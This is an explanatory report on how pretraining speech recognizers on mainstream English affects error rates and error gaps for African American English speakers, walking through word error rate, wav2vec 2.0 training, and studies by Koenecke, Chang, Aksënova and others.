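# Pretraining speech recognizers on mainstream English: how much labeled dialect data it saves and whether the error gap remains

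## How speech recognizers are pretrained and how a dialect gap is measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. It is used in phone assistants, captioning tools, medical dictation programs and customer-service lines. Developers traditionally built it from labeled data, meaning recordings with transcripts, measured in hours. Liang (2026), in *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, cites an estimate that transcribing one hour of fieldwork audio in an endangered language takes fifty or more hours of expert labor. English takes far less work per hour, but transcribing thousands of hours of it is still a lot of work.

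Developers now usually pretrain a large model on a great deal of audio and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller amount of labeled data for a particular task. Audio in mainstream varieties of English is easy to collect in bulk, unlike audio in other varieties, so developers hope that a model pretrained on mainstream English will need only a little transcribed dialect speech to serve dialect speakers well. Most of the experiments that test this, or test whether the model then serves dialect speakers as well as everyone else, concern African American English.

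### Counting the errors

The usual yardstick is the word error rate (WER). A person writes down what the speaker said, and this reference transcript serves as the truth. Suppose it reads "she was walking down to the store with my brother", and the software returns "she was working down the store with my other brother". One word is wrong (a substitution), one is missing (a deletion) and one is extra (an insertion). The formula is

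WER = (S + D + I) / N

where N is the number of words in the reference. Here that is 3 / 10, or 30%. The scoring program lines up the two texts in whichever way needs the fewest edits, a quantity called the Levenshtein distance. Because N counts only the reference words, WER can pass 100%: if someone answers "yes" and the software returns "guess it is", the score is 300%.

WER counts every word equally, so a dropped "the" adds as much to it as a wrong drug name. It also depends on what the transcriber chose to write. In African American English, "he nice" is a complete sentence. If the transcriber writes it that way and the software returns "he's nice", the software has made one error in two words, a WER of 50%, although the meaning is the same.

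### Training on speech without transcripts

Self-supervised pretraining trains a model on audio alone by having it predict hidden parts of the signal. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), from what was then Facebook AI, made the best-known case for this approach. OpenAI instead trained Whisper, another widely used model, on audio paired with transcripts from the web.

Their system begins with a convolutional network, a stack of filters that slides along the raw sound wave. About every 20 milliseconds, it produces a vector, a list of numbers, that covers 25 milliseconds of sound. The training program then picks 6.5% of these vectors at random as starting points and hides ten consecutive vectors from each. Some of these stretches overlap, so about 49% of the sequence is hidden, in gaps that average 299 milliseconds, roughly the length of a short word.

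A Transformer, the type of network that also underlies large language models, takes in the sequence with its gaps and computes a context vector for every position. A separate module converts each original, unblanked vector into a discrete unit by choosing one entry from each of two lists of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations. The lists are learned during training, along with the rest of the model.

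The task at each hidden step is to pick the true unit out of 101 candidates. The other 100 are distractors, units from other hidden steps in the same utterance. All the candidates therefore share one voice and one microphone, which give nothing away. If c is the context vector at the hidden step and q the true unit, the loss that training reduces is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(c, q)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′)/κ) ]

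The sum runs over all 101 candidates q′, sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and κ is a constant that Baevski and colleagues set to 0.1. A model that rates all the candidates equally has a loss of log 101, about 4.6. The loss approaches zero as the model rates the true unit further above the rest. A second, smaller term in the loss encourages the model to use all the entries in the two lists, since it could otherwise use only a handful.

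Pretraining uses no text, so the model first sees transcripts in fine-tuning. Baevski and colleagues added a layer on top of the Transformer that outputs a probability for each letter at each time step, and trained it with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). With CTC, nobody has to mark where each letter falls in the recording. CTC adds a blank symbol to the alphabet and turns a string of steps into a word by merging repeats and then dropping blanks, so c-c-blank-a-t-t and c-a-a-blank-t both become "cat". Training raises the total probability of all the strings that yield the reference transcript. Baevski and colleagues trained only the new layer for the first 10,000 updates, then trained the Transformer as well, but kept the convolutional network's pretrained weights fixed throughout. Another option, which takes less computation, is to freeze all the pretrained weights and train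 a small recognizer on the model's output.

### Ten minutes of labels

Baevski and colleagues tested the method on LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of audiobook readings, which has an easier test set called "clean" and a harder one called "other". Their larger model, pretrained on 53,200 hours of audiobooks without transcripts, gave these results:

| Labeled data for fine-tuning | WER, "clean" | WER, "other" |
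|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| 1 hour | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 10 hours | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 hours | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 960 hours | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 960 hours, no pretraining | 2.1% | 4.6% |

The top row, where the ten minutes consisted of 48 recordings, made the method famous. The bottom row is more useful for judging how much data pretraining saves. Without pretraining, a network of the same size needed all 960 labeled hours to reach 2.1% and 4.6%. The pretrained model did better with 100 hours and came close with ten.

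Some of the system's accuracy came from a language model, a separate program that rates how likely a sequence of words is. Baevski and colleagues trained it on the book text distributed with LibriSpeech. With ten minutes of labeled speech, their smaller speech model had error rates of 9.1% and 15.6% when paired with a simple language model, and 6.9% and 12.9% with a Transformer. The language model presumably helps less with speakers whose grammar differs from that of published books.

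The larger limitation is that the pretraining audio, fine-tuning audio and test recordings all came from LibriVox, a project in which volunteers read books aloud. A README file for the corpus, hosted by Avignon University, describes the accents as unmarked and mostly US English. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023) classes LibriSpeech as American English read speech and adds that reading aloud can mask an accent.

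The split between "clean" and "other" partly reflects accent. Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Librispeech*, ranked readers by how many errors a recognizer trained on Wall Street Journal readings made on them. They labeled the half with fewer errors "clean", expecting it to have better recordings and accents closer to US English. For the "other" test set, they drew speakers from the third quarter of the difficulty ranking within the "other" pool, which left out the hardest readers. A score of 8.2% on "other" therefore measures performance on moderately difficult audiobook readers. It doesn't show how well a model trained with ten minutes of labels would recognize a person talking to a friend in another dialect, so researchers went on to test pretrained models on African American English directly.

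### African American English and the recordings of it

Mainstream American English (MAE) is the variety that Americans treat as standard and that dominates speech collections. Many Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), which linguists also call African American Language or African American Vernacular English. ORAAL (2018), the Online Resources for African American Language project at the University of Oregon, describes AAE's structure as no less systematic than that of other varieties of English, so its differences from MAE are not mistakes.

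One grammatical difference between AAE and MAE is habitual "be". APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE gives the example "Sue be singing", which means that Sue usually sings, not that she is singing now. MAE has no verb form for this and needs a word like "usually". Another difference is the absence of "is" and "are", as in "He nice", from a speaker in Washington, DC. According to ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, AAE speakers never drop "am", so none would say "I coming over".

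AAE has its own pronunciation rules. Speakers may drop the last consonant of a cluster at the end of a word, so that "accept" sounds like "accep". According to APiCS Online, this applies to clusters whose consonants are both voiced or both voiceless, such as "nd" or "st", but not to "nt". Most Americans also drop the final consonant when the next word begins with a consonant, but AAE speakers may drop it before a vowel too. Pairs like "past" and "pass" can then sound identical, and a recognizer can tell them apart only from the surrounding words.

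A native dialect differs from a second-language accent. People whose first language is Spanish or Mandarin carry some of its sounds and habits into their English, and these vary with the first language and with how well they have learned English. Many AAE speakers have used AAE since childhood, while others use it only among close friends and family, and not every Black American speaks it. Speech collections and studies often group dialects and second-language accents together as "accented English", but training that makes a model more accurate on Mandarin speakers does not necessarily expose it to AAE features such as habitual "be".

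The main source of AAE recordings is the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which ORAAL describes as the first public corpus of its kind. It contains interviews with people born between 1888 and 2005, with transcripts aligned to the audio. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports that it has 222 primary speakers and about 159.5 hours of audio. Baevski and colleagues pretrained their larger model on far more audio, and CORAAL's total is equal to 0.3% of that amount.

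People may also shift toward standard forms in interviews when the interviewer is a stranger or is not African American. For that reason, *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) used only the 48 interviews in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well. Most speech-recognition experiments do not filter this way, so if the shift is common, they tend to understate how badly software does on everyday AAE.

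### Five commercial systems in 2020

The field's reference figures come from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The Black speakers came from CORAAL interviews in Princeville (North Carolina), Washington, DC, and Rochester (New York). The white speakers came from interviews in Sacramento and Humboldt County in a similar collection, Voices of California.

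The researchers matched 2,141 snippets from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length, for a total of 19.8 hours of audio. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) argues that without such matching, an effect of age or gender can be mistaken for an effect of race. The researchers also standardized spellings, changing "aks" to "ask" for example, so that a transcriber's rendering of a pronunciation would not count as a software error.

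The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems showed a gap. The average was highest for Black men, at 41%. WER exceeded 50% on 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers' snippets.

Region could explain part of the difference, since one group lived in the eastern United States and the other in California. Koenecke and colleagues had a linguist count AAE features per word in 150 snippets, and found that WER rose with the rate of these features. Princeville had the most AAE features and the highest error rates. Rochester had the fewest, and its median WER of 20% was close to the 18% and 15% at the two California sites. This pattern is hard to explain by region alone, though the Rochester sample had only 13 speakers, and the Princeville interviews were older and recorded on cassette tape.

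To test whether the cause was wording or sound, the researchers then compared 206 short utterances, such as "and then a lot of the", whose transcripts were identical across the two groups. Error rates for Black speakers were again about twice as high. Since the words were the same, pronunciation, rhythm or pitch must account for the difference, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the systems had probably been trained on too little audio from Black speakers. The test is good evidence that sound matters but weaker evidence that grammar does not, because phrases that white Californians also said word for word are unlikely to contain much AAE grammar.

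Koenecke and colleagues described the gap on identical phrases as equally large. Whether it was depends on how one measures it. The absolute gap is the dialect WER minus the standard WER, in percentage points. The relative gap divides that difference by the standard WER. Their figures work out as follows:

| Recordings and systems | Black speakers | White speakers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
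| All snippets, average of five systems | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 84% |
| All snippets, Microsoft (lowest WER) | 27% | 15% | 12 points | 80% |
| All snippets, Apple (highest WER) | 45% | 23% | 22 points | 96% |
| Identical phrases, average of five systems | 19.4% | 9.6% | 9.8 points | about 100% |

The absolute gap is 16 points on all snippets and about 10 on identical phrases, while the relative gap is 84% on all snippets and about 100% on identical phrases. Training on more labeled data can also shrink the absolute gap while widening the relative one. In the results of Baevski and colleagues, going from ten minutes of labels to 960 hours cut the gap between "clean" and "other" from 3.4 points to 1.5, but raised it from 71% to 83% of the "clean" WER. Errors fell on both sets, and one could report either that the harder speakers caught up or that they fell further behind.

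The absolute gap is the number of extra errors a dialect speaker faces per hundred words. The relative gap widens when improvements disproportionately help the speakers who already had better service, but it is unstable when error rates are near zero. For example, error rates of 2% and 1% give a relative gap of 100%. Readers can calculate either gap if a study reports both groups' error rates.

### Three questions about pretraining

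Koenecke and colleagues published their figures in March 2020, a few months before wav2vec 2.0 appeared, so the figures are a starting point rather than a test of that method. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) still finds performance gaps between standard and minority varieties of English in more recent systems.

The effect of pretraining on dialect speakers involves three questions, which are easier to see on a graph of word error rate (WER) against hours of labeled dialect speech. The graph has one falling curve for a model trained from scratch and another for a pretrained model.

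The vertical distance between the curves shows whether, and by how much, pretraining lowers dialect errors for a fixed number of labeled hours. At the far left of the graph, the number of hours is zero. Researchers call this a zero-shot test because the model is tested on the dialect without training on any labeled examples of it.

The horizontal distance between the curves shows any reduction in the hours of labeled speech needed to reach a given error rate with pretraining. This is the saving that matters to a company or university with a transcription budget. Measuring it requires several points on each curve. An experiment with a single amount of labeled data can show that errors fell, but not how many hours of transcription the pretraining replaced.

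To show whether pretraining narrows the gap, the graph needs a second pair of curves, for standard speakers. The answer can be no even if the answers to the other two questions are yes, because pretraining on mainstream English may well help mainstream speakers more. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) cite multilingual work in which the average WER improved while the disparities for the worst-served groups persisted or widened. The absolute gap can also shrink without anyone being better off. If standard speakers' WER rose from 19% to 30% and dialect speakers' stayed at 35%, the gap would fall from 16 to 5 percentage points.

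Error rates also don't measure how the errors affect people. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented varieties in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. When the software failed, 83% repeated themselves, and half said they had stopped using it. In Atlanta, where most participants were Black, 58% reported changing the way they spoke. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. Many blamed themselves even though they knew the software had not been made with them in mind; an Atlanta participant wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also have to repeat themselves, so it cannot show how much of this burden is due to dialect. Three quarters of the participants were still willing to record their voices to improve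 the software, though one added that the recordings should be paid for.

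## Four pretrained models tested on African American and mainstream speech

Pretraining has helped with languages that have very little transcribed speech. In Cook Islands Māori, one team reached a WER of 23% with four hours of recordings. Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, cite this result as a reason pretraining might work for AAE too. They tested four pretrained models on AAE and MAE. Pretraining lowered error rates for both groups but removed a larger share of the errors for mainstream speakers.

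### A recognizer trained on audiobooks

The four models were wav2vec 2.0 and three later models of the same kind, HuBERT, WavLM and XLS-R. Each has about 317 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were pretrained mostly on audiobooks, while WavLM and XLS-R were pretrained on a wider mix of audio.

Chang and colleagues froze the weights of all four models and trained a small recognizer on their output. Each layer of a pretrained model outputs a vector for every moment of the recording. The recognizer blends the vectors from the different layers in proportions it learns during training. A small Transformer then turns the blend into text, choosing from a list of 5,000 words and pieces of words.

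The researchers trained the recognizer on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks, in which AAE constructions such as habitual "be" are rare. They used no labeled AAE for training, so the test was zero-shot. They also left out a separate language model, which might have favored MAE independently of the pretrained audio models.

For comparison, they used the same 100 hours to train a baseline without pretraining. It had the same design, but its input was filter-bank features (FBANK), which record the sound's energy in a series of frequency bands. A fixed formula computes these features from the sound wave, so the difference between the baseline and the other systems shows what the pretrained models contribute.

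### Pairing Black and white speakers

For AAE, the researchers used the CORAAL clips from Princeville, Washington and Rochester that Koenecke and colleagues had prepared. For MAE, they used the Nationwide Speech Project (NSP), which includes five-minute interviews with 60 white speakers aged 18 to 25, ten from each of six US dialect regions. This regional spread makes the comparison less open to objection than the earlier one, whose white speakers all lived in California.

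The CORAAL speakers were also older than the NSP speakers, 43 on average compared with 19, and age can affect error rates. Chang and colleagues therefore used propensity-score matching, as Koenecke's team had. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how likely a clip is to come from a Black speaker, given the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. This estimate is the clip's propensity score. They then paired each NSP clip with the CORAAL clip that had the nearest score, using no clip twice.

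This produced 922 pairs and lowered the average age on the CORAAL side to 25. The match is still looser than the earlier one by Koenecke and colleagues, who rejected any pair whose scores differed by more than 0.001, because Chang and colleagues kept every NSP clip. Matching also balances only the characteristics that go into the score, so it does not control for microphones, background noise, topics of conversation or transcribers' habits.

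### Lower error rates and wider relative gaps

The error rates below are from Chang and colleagues, and the two gaps follow from them.

| Model | WER, AAE (CORAAL) | WER, MAE (NSP) | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining (FBANK) | 74.8% | 65.3% | 9.5 points | 15% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 52.8% | 37.2% | 15.6 points | 42% |
| HuBERT | 43.7% | 29.8% | 13.9 points | 47% |
| WavLM | 28.1% | 21.3% | 6.8 points | 32% |
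| XLS-R | 52.7% | 39.0% | 13.7 points | 35% |

Averaged over the four models, pretraining cut the WER for AAE speakers from 74.8% to 44.3% without any transcribed AAE. For mainstream speakers, it cut the WER from 65.3% to 31.8%. The reductions were similar in percentage points, 30.5 and 33.5, but pretraining removed 40.8% of the errors for AAE speakers and 51.3% for mainstream speakers.

Compared with the baseline, the relative gap more than doubled in all four models. The absolute gap grew in three of them and shrank in WavLM, from 9.5 points to 6.8. WavLM also had a lower WER on AAE than any of the other three had on MAE, so the choice of model mattered more than the dialect. Character error rates show the same pattern, and WavLM is again the only model with a smaller absolute gap than the baseline.

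Some of the growth in the relative gap is arithmetic. The baseline got about two thirds of the words wrong even for mainstream speakers, so it had little room to do much worse on anyone else. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, demonstrated this effect by silencing 30% of the audio in each recording and running nine speech recognizers on the result. Error rates rose steeply, and the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups shrank in all nine.

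The comparison changes again if one counts the words a system gets right, roughly 100 minus the WER. With the baseline, AAE speakers had 25 correct words per hundred, 73% as many as the 35 for mainstream speakers. With the pretrained models, that percentage ranged from 75% (wav2vec 2.0) to 91% (WavLM), so all four brought AAE speakers closer to parity, though none reached it. The widening relative gap in WER is therefore good evidence that pretraining removed a larger share of mainstream speakers' errors, but it would be wrong to conclude that pretraining made AAE speakers worse off.

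### Errors and dialect density

If AAE itself causes the extra errors, clips with more AAE features should have more of them. The count of AAE features per word that Koenecke and colleagues used, known as dialect density, makes it possible to check this. One speaker in Princeville said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." A linguist counted five features in these 13 words:

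- no final "t" in "at"
- "dat" for "that"
- a vowel in place of the "r" in "Enterprise"
- "name" without the plural "-s"
- "done" to mark a completed change

The density is 5/13, or 0.38, well above the average of 0.11 for the 150 clips that the linguist coded. The average was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester. The measure mostly captures pronunciation, since the average clip had 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammar features.

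Chang and colleagues ran their models on the same 150 clips and calculated the correlation between WER and density, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.44 for HuBERT, 0.51 for wav2vec 2.0, 0.59 for XLS-R and 0.61 for WavLM. For wav2vec 2.0, one more AAE feature per ten words was associated with about ten more errors per hundred words. The commercial systems of 2020 had a higher correlation, 0.74, but that figure was based on the average WER of five systems, and averaging reduces the random variation that weakens a correlation.

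The baseline's correlation was 0.46, lower than that of three of the four pretrained models. Chang and colleagues suggest from this that pretraining may help least with the clips that have the most AAE features. The evidence is weak, because HuBERT's correlation is slightly below the baseline's and wav2vec 2.0's is practically level with it, given that with 150 clips chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.06 in either direction.

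Some of the transcription errors reflect AAE features. Across the four models, "it's" was transcribed as "is" 461 times, "and" as "an" 207 times and "that" as "dat" 69 times. These spellings follow the speaker's pronunciation, and a language model or a simple spelling rule could correct some of them. Errors involving grammar instead shifted the transcripts toward MAE. The models added an "-s" that the speaker had not said 1,268 times on CORAAL, compared with 711 times on NSP.

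Chang and colleagues point out that reducing "nd" to "n" made up a larger share of the pretrained models' errors than of the baseline's. But the four pretrained models made this error 876 times in total, an average of 219 each, compared with 306 times for the baseline. Pretraining reduced this error, but by less than it reduced others.

### What the study leaves open about labeled hours

In their conclusion, Chang and colleagues write that pretraining on Mainstream American English (MAE) "reduces the amount of labeled data needed" to reach lower error rates on MAE. This claim is only about mainstream speakers, and it rests on earlier work, because this study always used the same 100 hours of labeled audiobooks.

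It also used no labeled AAE for training, so it measured each model's error rate only at zero hours of AAE data. Error rates on AAE might drop sharply after one hour of transcripts or hardly change after fifty, so the results can't show how many hours of AAE transcription pretraining replaces, or whether it replaces any. Chang and colleagues call training on AAE an obvious way to reduce the disparity, but say their aim was to draw attention to it.

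### Frozen weights and audiobook speech

Product developers usually fine-tune the pretrained model instead of freezing it, which makes it more accurate. The frozen wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 5.8% on the "clean" LibriSpeech test. Baevski and colleagues got 2.0% by fine-tuning on the same 100 labeled hours, though they also used a language model and much more pretraining audio. A fine-tuned model might conceivably also have a smaller error gap.

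Later results give little support to that hope. Ginjala and colleagues tested a version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech. They used recordings from Fair-Speech, a set of voice commands from 593 people in the United States that Veliche, Huang and colleagues collected for Meta and described in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024). The WER was 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers. The absolute gap of 15.3 points is almost the same as the frozen model's 15.6 on interviews, and the relative gap of 58% is larger.

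Race is only a stand-in for dialect here, since Fair-Speech has no information on who speaks AAE. The Black participants also included many more men than women, and men had higher error rates in this collection, which probably enlarges the gap. Differences in wording could also contribute. Veliche and colleagues, who made the recordings, say participants answered broad prompts in their own words, although Ginjala and colleagues describe them as reading identical sentences.

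Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, fine-tuned several pretrained models on English recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' readings. They measured how far each group's WER was from the overall WER before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the overall WER but barely changed these distances. The groups were defined by age, gender, native language and US regional dialect, so the result applies to AAE only by analogy. Neither this experiment nor the wav2vec 2.0 test involved fine-tuning on a collection of dialect speech, which could have a different effect.

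Newer systems make far fewer errors for both groups. On Fair-Speech, Ginjala and colleagues measured word error rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which feeds audio into a large language model. The absolute gap was 5.7 points, down from 15.3 with wav2vec 2.0, but the relative gap rose from 58% to about 200%. They also found near parity with Whisper-large-v3, at 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. However, with the small version of Whisper, they measured 10.5% for white speakers, while Veliche and colleagues measured 4.5% with the same model on the same collection. The two teams roughly agree on Black speakers, at 18.6% and 17.0%. Something in how Ginjala's team ran or scored Whisper may have raised the error rate for white speakers and hidden a gap.

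Another complication is that Chang and colleagues trained their recognizer on people reading books aloud and tested it on people talking in interviews. The change of style alone greatly increased errors, with wav2vec 2.0 making more than six times as many on the white NSP speakers as on audiobooks. If the CORAAL interviews were more relaxed than the NSP ones, this effect would have been larger for CORAAL, whatever the dialect. Comparing identical phrases would have helped to settle this, but the matched clips had only 250 two-word and 39 three-word sequences in common.

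### Cassette tapes and a soundproofed booth

The NSP researchers recorded their speakers in a booth built to keep out noise. The CORAAL interviews were recorded in different years and on different equipment, including cassettes for Princeville. Two programs that rate audio quality from 1 to 5 scored the matched CORAAL clips 3.45 and 2.29 and the NSP clips 3.66 and 3.00.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, call this problem "confounding by provenance". A confounder affects the outcome and also varies with the supposed cause, so its effect can be mistaken for that of the cause. Poor audio raises WER, and CORAAL's audio is worst in some of the places where the dialect is most distinctive. Princeville has both the cassette tapes and the highest dialect density, so even the correlation between density and WER may partly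 reflect the tapes. Calculating the correlation within a single site would help separate the effects of dialect and audio quality.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of recording equipment using professionally recorded interviews with Black residents of Princeville from a documentary film about the town. Whisper's WER was 29% on 316 utterances from the film, against 56% on the CORAAL interviews from Princeville. The film's figure is close to the 25% to 27% that Whisper had on digital CORAAL recordings from Georgia. Filmmakers choose clear passages, and people may speak more carefully on camera, so better equipment may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the 27-point difference is larger than any gap between AAE and MAE in Chang's results.

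Li and colleagues tested no white speakers, so their figures can't show how much of the AAE–MAE gap comes from recording quality. In Chang and colleagues' tests, WER averaged over the four models was 46.3% in Princeville and 40.1% in Rochester, where the interviews were digital. If WER on all the CORAAL clips had matched Rochester's, the gap would have been about 8 points instead of 12.5. Tape recording can therefore account for at most about a third of the gap, and probably less, because Princeville speakers also use more AAE features. The effect is smaller than in Li's test, perhaps because Koenecke's team, which selected the clips, had left out interviews with poor audio.

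That still leaves a gap of 8 points between Rochester and NSP. Rochester speakers use few AAE features, so some of this difference may come from the booth. No NSP region had an average WER above 34.5%, so regional accents among white speakers don't account for the gap.

Recording quality could also explain part of WavLM's advantage. Its developers at Microsoft mixed noise and other voices into the pretraining audio, so WavLM may have a smaller gap because it handles poor recordings better rather than because it handles AAE better.

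Transcription seems a smaller problem, because Chang and colleagues applied the same spelling rules to both collections, for example writing "sposta" as "supposed to". They used a program to find where each NSP utterance began and ended, and its mistakes may have raised the MAE error rate, which would make the measured gap too small.

### Black and white speakers on the same equipment

Studies that record both groups in the same setting avoid most of these problems. In *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 18 Black and 16 white mathematics tutors who taught on the same online platform. They matched 6,286 utterances from each group on the tutor's pronouns and graduation year, utterance length and background noise. Whisper's WER was 48% for Black tutors and 39% for white tutors, a relative gap of 23%. On short phrases with identical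 wording, the rates were 58% and 52%.

In *Decoding disparities* (2024), Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues recorded home-care patients in New York with the same type of clip-on microphone. They tested wav2vec 2.0, Whisper and two Amazon systems, and all four were less accurate for Black patients. But the transcripts covered only five Black and five white patients, so a few unusual speakers could have produced the difference.

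The relative gaps in Chang's study, 32% to 47%, lie between the 23% for the tutors and the 58% for wav2vec 2.0 on Fair-Speech, where both groups used mobile devices. Gaps of this size can evidently arise even when one group isn't recorded on cassette and the other in a booth. The other two studies compare speakers by race and use different models, so we can't tell from them how much of Chang's gap is due to recording conditions. Measuring that would require running the same four frozen models on AAE and MAE speakers recorded in the same way.

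Ezema and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper on about 8,000 utterances from each group of tutors. On a separate set of utterances, WER fell from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors. The gap narrowed from 12 points to 7 in absolute terms and from 37% to 26% in relative terms.

Li and colleagues had less success with CORAAL. Fine-tuning Whisper on its transcripts lowered the average WER on other CORAAL utterances from 34% to 27%, but raised the WER on the Princeville documentary from 29% to 82%. This suggests that the model adapted to CORAAL's recordings and transcripts more than to AAE, though a fault in the training procedure might be the cause.

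## What changes when the pretraining audio changes

Chang and colleagues' tests don't establish whether more varied pretraining audio helps dialect speakers. WavLM, which had the smallest gap between AAE and MAE, learned from more varied audio than wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. But XLS-R's audio was varied too, and it did no better on AAE than wav2vec 2.0. The four models also differ in design, so to isolate the effect of the audio, researchers have to pretrain otherwise identical models on different recordings and then train them on the same labeled data.

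### Audiobooks compared with YouTube

Aksënova, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Accented Speech Recognition*, ran this experiment at Google. They trained every model on the same labeled data, SpeechStew, and varied only the wav2vec 2.0 pretraining. SpeechStew contains about 5,000 hours from seven public collections, including audiobooks, TED talks, news broadcasts and telephone calls. One model had no pretraining, one was pretrained on Libri-Light (about 60,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks), and one was pretrained on untranscribed YouTube audio.

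The team tested the models on CORAAL interviews from Atlanta (11 hours), Washington (34.5 hours) and Princeville (31 hours). They also used 18 hours of second-language English from the GMU accent archive, whose speakers have 200 different native languages. The word error rates were:

| Pretraining | Atlanta | Washington | Princeville | Second-language accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 16.6% | 24.7% | 8.2% |
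| Audiobooks | 16.8% | 17.0% | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| YouTube | 14.2% | 15.3% | 20.1% | 4.7% |
| YouTube, plus self-training | 12.5% | 14.0% | 20.3% | 4.0% |

Averaged over the three AAE sites, audiobook pretraining removed about 5% of the errors and YouTube pretraining about 16%. For second-language speakers, the reductions were 34% and 43%. In Washington, audiobook pretraining raised the WER by 0.4 points. Aksënova and colleagues give one figure per setup, so this difference could be random variation between training runs, but there is no sign that the audiobooks helped there.

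Speaking style may explain why the same audiobooks helped second-language speakers so much more. Everyone in the GMU archive reads the same short paragraph aloud, as an audiobook reader would, while the CORAAL speakers are in conversation. Whatever the reason, a large improvement on second-language "accented speech" doesn't reliably predict how much recognition of AAE will improve.

YouTube has more conversation than audiobooks do, and probably more background noise and more AAE. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. The amount of audio may also have mattered. Aksënova and colleagues don't say how many hours of YouTube audio they used here, but they used a million hours, about 17 times the size of Libri-Light, in a second experiment that also tried adding synthetic speech to the pretraining.

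The last row of the table reflects self-training as well as a change in pretraining. In self-training, one model transcribes extra recordings, and another trains on these pseudo-labels as if a person had written them. Self-training lowered the WER in Atlanta and Washington but not in Princeville, where speakers use the most AAE features. The reason may be that a model that mistranscribes those features passes its errors on to the model trained on its pseudo-labels. Aksënova and colleagues describe the total reduction for AAE as 18% to 28%, though in Washington it was 16%.

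Pretraining made much less difference here than in Chang's study. In Chang's study, wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on audiobooks made 29% fewer errors on AAE than the baseline, with 100 labeled hours. In the Google study, which used 5,000 labeled hours, audiobook pretraining reduced errors by only 5%. The studies also differ in other ways, since Chang's team froze the pretrained weights and used only audiobooks as labeled data. Still, one would expect a smaller benefit with more labeled speech if pretraining can partly substitute for it. The Google team did not vary the number of labeled hours either, so it remains unknown how much labeled data pretraining saves, if any.

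### Did the gap change?

The Google experiment had no comparable recordings of MAE speakers, so it did not measure the gap. Aksënova and colleagues report that pretraining did no harm on standard test sets but give no figures. The relative gap narrowed if YouTube pretraining removed less than 16% of the errors on MAE interviews and widened if it removed more.

Among AAE speakers, the WER without pretraining was 8.1 points higher in Princeville than in Washington. Audiobook pretraining reduced this difference to 5.0 points and YouTube pretraining to 4.8, but with self-training it was 6.3. The narrowing could mean that pretraining helps most where the dialect is most distinctive, or that it helps recognizers handle the sound of cassette recordings.

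Google's later Universal Speech Model raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Google USM*, pretrained a two-billion-parameter model on 12 million hours of unlabeled YouTube audio in more than 300 languages. For English, they then trained it on 3,500 hours of audio with user-uploaded transcripts and 100,000 hours with pseudo-labels. The model's WER on CORAAL was 11.2%, or 12.1% with a different output component.

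Whisper's WER on the same recordings was 23.9% when it processed them as long files and 13.2% when the researchers cut them into segments first. Segmenting alone removed nearly half of Whisper's errors by reducing how often it output text that nobody had spoken. The Universal Speech Model did slightly better than Whisper did on the segmented audio, although it was trained on far less transcribed English. However, Zhang and colleagues did not use CORAAL to test a version without pretraining, so it is unknown how much the 12 million hours of pretraining audio helped.

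They also had no matched MAE interviews. The closest comparison is a set of US English YouTube videos, on which the model's WER was 14.4%, higher than on CORAAL. YouTube videos and sociolinguistic interviews differ in too many other ways for this to show that the model works better for AAE speakers than for everyone else.

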